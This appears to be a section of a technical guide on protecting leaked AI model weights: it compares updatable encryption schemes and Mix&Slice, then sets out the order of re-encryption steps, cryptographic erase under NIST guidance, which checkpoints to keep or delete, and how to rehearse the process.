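Updatable encryption lets a customer change the key on a stored file without moving the file. The customer sends the storage server a short token, and the server uses it to convert the ciphertext from the old key to the new one without learning the plaintext. *Improving Speed and Security in Updatable Encryption Schemes* (Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual alternatives as unattractive. The customer can download the data, re-encrypt it and upload it again, which is slow, or give the cloud both keys, which lets the cloud read everything.

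One family of schemes relies on a function F that turns a key and a block number into a random-looking mask, with the property that F(k₁, i) + F(k₂, i) = F(k₁ + k₂, i). Encryption adds the mask to each message block:

cᵢ = mᵢ + F(k, i)

To move to a new key k′, the customer sends the server the token Δ = k′ − k. The server adds F(Δ, i) to each block i and gets mᵢ + F(k′, i), the same message encrypted under the new key.

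A toy version, far too simple to be secure, shows the arithmetic. Let F(k) be 3 × k, working modulo 17. Encrypting the message 5 under the old key 4 gives 5 + 3 × 4 = 17, which is 0 modulo 17. If the new key is 9, the token is 9 − 4 = 5, and the server adds 3 × 5 to get 15. The holder of the new key subtracts 3 × 9 = 27 and gets −12, which is 5 modulo 17.

In the schemes that Boneh and colleagues tested, the mask key is stored in a short header that the customer's main key decrypts. The header is 80 bytes in their two schemes built on such masks. With one header for each of the 14,902 chunks in the 1 TB file, the developer would download about 1.2 MB to prepare the tokens.

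The speeds vary enormously. Boneh and colleagues measured these on one thread with 100 KB messages, and the time for 1 TB follows from them:

| Scheme | How it works | Re-encryption speed | Time for 1 TB | File growth, for 32 KB messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested AES | The server adds another layer of ordinary encryption | 3,766 MB/s | 4.4 minutes | 3% with room for 20 updates, 19% for 128 |
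| Lattice-based masks | Masks from a mathematical problem on lattices, with small errors that padding absorbs | 80 MB/s | 3.5 hours | 36% |
| ReCrypt (Everspaugh and colleagues, 2017) | Masks from elliptic curves | 0.14 MB/s | 83 days | 3% |

A server with 100 cores could run the lattice scheme over 1 TB in a few minutes. ReCrypt would take most of a day, and every model server would need a similar amount of time whenever it decrypted the file to load the model. The SHINE schemes of Boyd, Davies and colleagues (2019) need one exponentiation, a comparatively slow operation, for each message block during an update, which would be 31 billion for 1 TB with 32-byte blocks.

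Of these schemes, only nested AES approaches the speed of ordinary AES, but every update adds a layer that model servers must remove when they load the file. It decrypts faster than the lattice scheme until a file has gone through about 50 updates. The owner must set the maximum number of updates when first encrypting the file.

All the schemes lose their protection if the party that converts the file already has the old key. In the toy example, a thief who kept the old key, 4, and sees the token, 5, can add them to get the new key, 9. Nested AES has the same problem. The storage server must know the key of the layer it adds, and a thief with that key can remove the new layer and open the old one with the stolen key. A developer should assume that attackers control its storage buckets, so sending update tokens after a leak could let the thief decrypt the new file as well.

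The schemes also don't protect old copies of the ciphertext. Boneh and colleagues say the customer must trust the cloud to discard them, whichever way the customer changes keys.

Updatable encryption also complicates integrity checks. A signed manifest of hashes of the encrypted chunks stops matching when the storage server converts the chunks, so the developer has to sign hashes of the plaintext or read the whole file back. ReCrypt and the lattice scheme don't meet the strictest integrity definition in the paper by Boneh and colleagues when an attacker can have the server convert altered ciphertexts. The forgery described in the paper still decrypts to the original message, so it shouldn't change a model's weights.

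These schemes save bandwidth between a customer and a distant storage service. A developer that can run an attested machine in the same region as the storage doesn't need that saving, since it can rewrite 1 TB with ordinary AES-GCM in minutes. Updatable encryption could make sense for routine rotation of a large archive whose keys haven't leaked, but the owner would have to store the archive in that format from the start.

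### Mix&Slice

Another idea is to rewrite only a small part of the file, which takes almost no work. *Mix&Slice* (Bacis, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, 2016) describes a format in which losing any small part makes the rest unreadable, even to someone who has the key.

AES already behaves this way on a small scale. It turns 16 bytes into 16 others, and anyone missing 4 bytes of the output has to guess them to recover the input. Mix&Slice spreads the effect over a longer stretch of data:

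1. The owner cuts the file into macro-blocks, for example of 4 KiB, and encrypts each 16-byte block inside them.
2. The owner forms new 16-byte blocks by taking 4 bytes from each of four different blocks, and encrypts again. Each piece now depends on 64 bytes of the original.
3. After five rounds, every piece depends on all 4,096 bytes of its macro-block.
4. The owner slices the result into 1,024 fragments. The first fragment contains the first 4-byte piece of every macro-block, the next contains the second piece, and so on.

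To revoke access, the owner picks a fragment at random, encrypts it with a new key and overwrites the stored version. For the 1 TB file, a fragment is slightly under 1 GB. Updating all three regional copies and 400 local caches would mean writing 394 GB instead of 403 TB.

This method slows decryption because a server does five rounds of AES each time it loads the model. Bacis and colleagues still reached 2.5 GB/s on a four-core desktop processor from the early 2010s, fast enough to load 1 TB in under seven minutes. Larger macro-blocks make fragments smaller. With 1 GiB macro-blocks, a fragment of the 1 TB file would be less than 4 kB, but decryption would need 14 rounds.

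The size of the pieces sets the level of security. With 4-byte pieces, an attacker who is missing one fragment faces about 4.3 billion guesses for each macro-block, or roughly 2⁶⁰ for the whole file, which a state programme might attempt. With 8-byte pieces, each macro-block takes 2⁶⁴ guesses, but this requires nine rounds of AES instead of five.

Mix&Slice protects a file from someone who kept the key but has to download the file after the owner has overwritten a fragment. It doesn't protect against someone who copied the whole file earlier, because the old fragments and the old key still work together. Bacis and colleagues calculate that a user who saved s of the f fragments has a (s/f)ⁿ chance of still being able to read the file after the owner overwrites n different fragments chosen at random. A user with half the fragments has a 50% chance after one revocation and 25% after two, while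 a user with all of them can always read the file.

The researchers consider such hoarding pointless, because a user willing to store that much could have saved the plaintext while still authorised. That reasoning suits a company withdrawing an employee's access to a document, but it suits model weights poorly because the thief may never have had authorised access. An employee of the hosting company who had copied the encrypted file earlier would still have every fragment after the developer overwrote one.

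The method also assumes that overwriting a fragment deletes the old one, which is not true if the bucket keeps earlier versions of its files.

The journal version of the conference paper, *Mix&Slice for Efficient Access Revocation on Outsourced Data* (2023), keeps the same approach, as does Rosa's encyclopedia entry, *Mix&Slice* (2025). According to Rosa, re-encrypting a small portion guarantees that the data becomes unintelligible to people who have lost access. This guarantee covers someone who kept the key, but not someone who kept a copy of the file.

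For the developer in the running example, restricting read access to the old file achieves nearly the same thing on the first day and needs no special format. Ordinary re-encryption then replaces the file.

### The order of work

The developer should begin re-encrypting only after every region enforces the new release policy and read access to the old ciphertext is limited to the re-encryption job and the servers that still need it.

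| Step | Typical failure | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the new data key | Somebody copies the old key's release policy along with its other settings | A test machine below the minimum version receives the new key |
| 2. Re-encrypt on hardware that the flaw doesn't affect | A job scheduler places the work on an affected machine | The release log shows that chip requesting the new key |
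| 3. Verify the hashes | The check reads the job's local output instead of the uploaded copies | The storage log shows no complete read of the new file in one or more regions |
| 4. Release the new key only to accepted machines | A test environment or backup region has its own, older policy | The log shows a chip or firmware version that the main policy refuses |
| 5. Move traffic to the new file | A loader falls back to the old manifest when the new one gives an error | The key service still receives requests for the old key |
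| 6. Delete the old ciphertext everywhere | A cache, backup or replication job keeps a copy or restores one | A search by hash finds old chunks after the deletion |
| 7. Destroy the old data key | A forgotten job still depends on it, or a wrapped copy survives in a backup | Jobs fail when the key service disables the key, or a search finds its identifier in an old manifest |

The machine that re-encrypts the checkpoint holds the old key, the new key and the plaintext, so it is the most sensitive machine in the process. Fabricked affects only AMD, so the developer could use an Intel server or a patched AMD server in its own building. The job should process one chunk at a time in protected memory and write no plaintext to disk. If it crashes, the developer should restart it with a fresh data key to avoid repeating a nonce under the same key.

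The developer should compare the re-encrypted file's plaintext with a hash that it recorded when it first exported the model. Checking only that the new file matches the old one isn't enough, because if the thief has altered the old file, re-encryption gives the altered weights a new signature. If no such hash exists, the developer can compare the plaintext with a copy that it encrypted under a different key, such as the final training checkpoint, after converting the weights to the same number format.

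A second machine should do the check by reading each regional copy from storage. Otherwise, a memory fault on the re-encryption machine could corrupt a chunk before the job hashed it, and the hash would match the corrupted chunk. It also helps to load the model on one server and compare its answers to a fixed set of prompts with those from a server still running the old file.

**Confirming that traffic has moved.** Requests for the old key should fall to zero as the servers restart. This doesn't prove that every server has switched, because a server that hasn't restarted doesn't need to request any key. The developer should also compare its fleet inventory with the release log to confirm that every chip has either received the new key or left service. In the running example, those chips should total 400.

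Loaders that fall back to the old manifest are particularly dangerous because customers notice nothing and the failure stays hidden until somebody deletes the old file. Retiring the old key version in the key service, once all accepted servers have the new file, makes the failure visible.

The search for copies encrypted under the old key should use hashes of the encrypted chunks, because the old and new files have the same name and almost the same size. It has to cover every bucket, backup and local disk, including the disks of servers that were out for repair during the restarts. Deleting a file from a bucket that keeps versions often only hides the latest version. Staff should switch off replication and backup jobs for the old file before they delete anything, because those jobs may restore it. Some backups have a retention lock that blocks deletion until a set date. The developer should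 record each of these backups, the date its lock ends and who can read it.

Once the hashes match, there is little reason to keep the old file in case the new one fails, because both files contain the same weights. If the team still wants a fallback during the five hours of restarts, it can keep one copy of the old file in a bucket that only accepted servers can read and delete the others.

The developer should destroy the old key last, because destroying it before every server has moved to the new key could take the model offline. The developer should first disable the old key for a week or two. Disabling it is easy to reverse and shows whether any job still needs it. Before destroying the key, the developer should save its identifier and commitment in the incident record. If a key turns up on a stolen laptop or a criminal forum years later, the developer can use the commitment to check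 whether it is the same one.

### Erasing a file by destroying its key

Cryptographic erase deletes data by destroying every copy of its encryption key, so that only useless ciphertext remains. The standard US guidance is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published in final form in September 2025. In the July draft, NIST noted that cryptographic erase typically takes a fraction of a second and may be the only practical way to purge data from cloud storage, since customers can't reach the physical disks.

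Under the draft's conditions, the owner must have encrypted all the data before storing it, know where the keys are, and destroy all copies of them. If wrapping keys protect the data key, the owner must be able to destroy those too. NIST also warns against relying on the method when backups or third parties hold the keys, unless the owner is very confident about how they stored and managed them. According to NIST's announcement, the final version expands the types of keys that owners may use and clarifies when externally managed keys may be acceptable. The clarification matters for weights because the master key is normally kept in a cloud provider's key service.

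If a data key leaks, the developer can destroy its own copies but not the thief's. Destroying them would make the old file unreadable to the developer and every legitimate server, while the thief could still decrypt any remaining ciphertext. Deleting the old ciphertext therefore matters most, and destroying the key is mainly housekeeping.

The developer can make that deletion more reliable by setting up a second layer of encryption in advance. Cloud storage services can encrypt each file again under a master key that the customer controls. If the developer uses a separate master key for each version of the weight file and never releases it to model servers, a leak of the data key doesn't expose it. Destroying the master key then makes the copies in that service unreadable, even to somebody with the data key, including forgotten versions and traces on the provider's disks. This doesn't affect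 copies on the servers' local disks or anything the thief downloaded earlier, because the storage service removes its layer of encryption when it sends a file.

### Which checkpoints to re-encrypt and which to delete

If the training checkpoints have their own data keys, a leak of the data key for the weights file in service doesn't expose them. The archive needs work if a master key that wraps its data keys leaked, or if the training machines had the same flaw. In that case, the developer shouldn't just follow the order of a file list, because the order affects how soon the most valuable weights are safe.

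| Files | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights of a model not yet released | Re-encrypt first | They have the longest useful life ahead, and few people have had access to them |
| Weights now in service | Re-encrypt next, or at the same time | They are valuable, but more machines and people have handled them |
| Parent models of products in service | Re-encrypt soon | A thief could fine-tune them or use them to study the products |
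| The last few checkpoints of each recent training run | Re-encrypt those that the developer needs, delete the rest | They are nearly as good as the final weights |
| Early checkpoints | Delete most of them | They are worth less to a thief and seldom useful to the developer |
| Optimizer state from finished runs | Delete | The developer needs it only to resume training |

Within each row, the copies that a suspect party can read should come first. Files that the attacker probably already has, along with the key, should come last, because re-encrypting them would restore little confidentiality.

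Deleting files shortens the job far more than any faster encryption method. If the developer keeps 10 of the 200 checkpoints and drops their optimizer state, 40 TB remains. At 100 GB/s, that takes less than seven minutes each way, compared with 6.7 hours for the full 2.4 PB. The monthly storage bill would fall from $48,000 to $800. The late checkpoints need the most care, because a developer that re-encrypts the final weights but forgets a checkpoint from the last day of training leaves a near copy under the old key.

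The developer has to keep some checkpoints. Researchers may need early ones to study how a model's behaviour developed, and lawyers may require the developer to preserve evidence. Restoring a file from long-term archive storage can take hours, so the developer should request archived checkpoints on the first day.

### What to measure in a rehearsal

The rehearsal should use a file of random parameters with the same size and format as the real model, so that a mistake exposes nothing. A 10 GB sample is too small because each server would download it in about three seconds, and the test wouldn't show what happens when 400 servers request a terabyte at once.

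The rehearsal should cover all seven steps, including the destruction of the old key, and record:

- **Time for each step.** The plan allows 15 minutes for each batch of restarts. If a batch really takes 25 minutes, the fleet needs more than eight hours instead of five.
- **Time spent waiting for people.** The signing key for the manifest may need two approvers, and reaching them at night could take longer than re-encrypting the file.
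- **Throughput inside the confidential VM.** The published cipher speeds come from ordinary programs, and the job also has to hash, upload and download.
- **Key requests under the wrong policy.** A machine below the minimum version should fail to get the new key in every region.
- **Requests for the old key after the switch.** Each one points to a loader, cache or script that somebody forgot.
- **Servers that fail to load the new file.** The reasons matter more than the number, since one outdated loader can affect a whole region.

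The search for old copies is the hardest part of the rehearsal to test, because nobody knows how many copies there are. To get around this, the organiser can hide ten copies of the test file beforehand, without telling the team, in plausible places such as an old backup, a test bucket and the disk of a server awaiting repair. If the team finds eight, it might miss about one real copy in five. Ten copies give only a rough estimate, but the locations of the two it missed also show where its inventory is incomplete.
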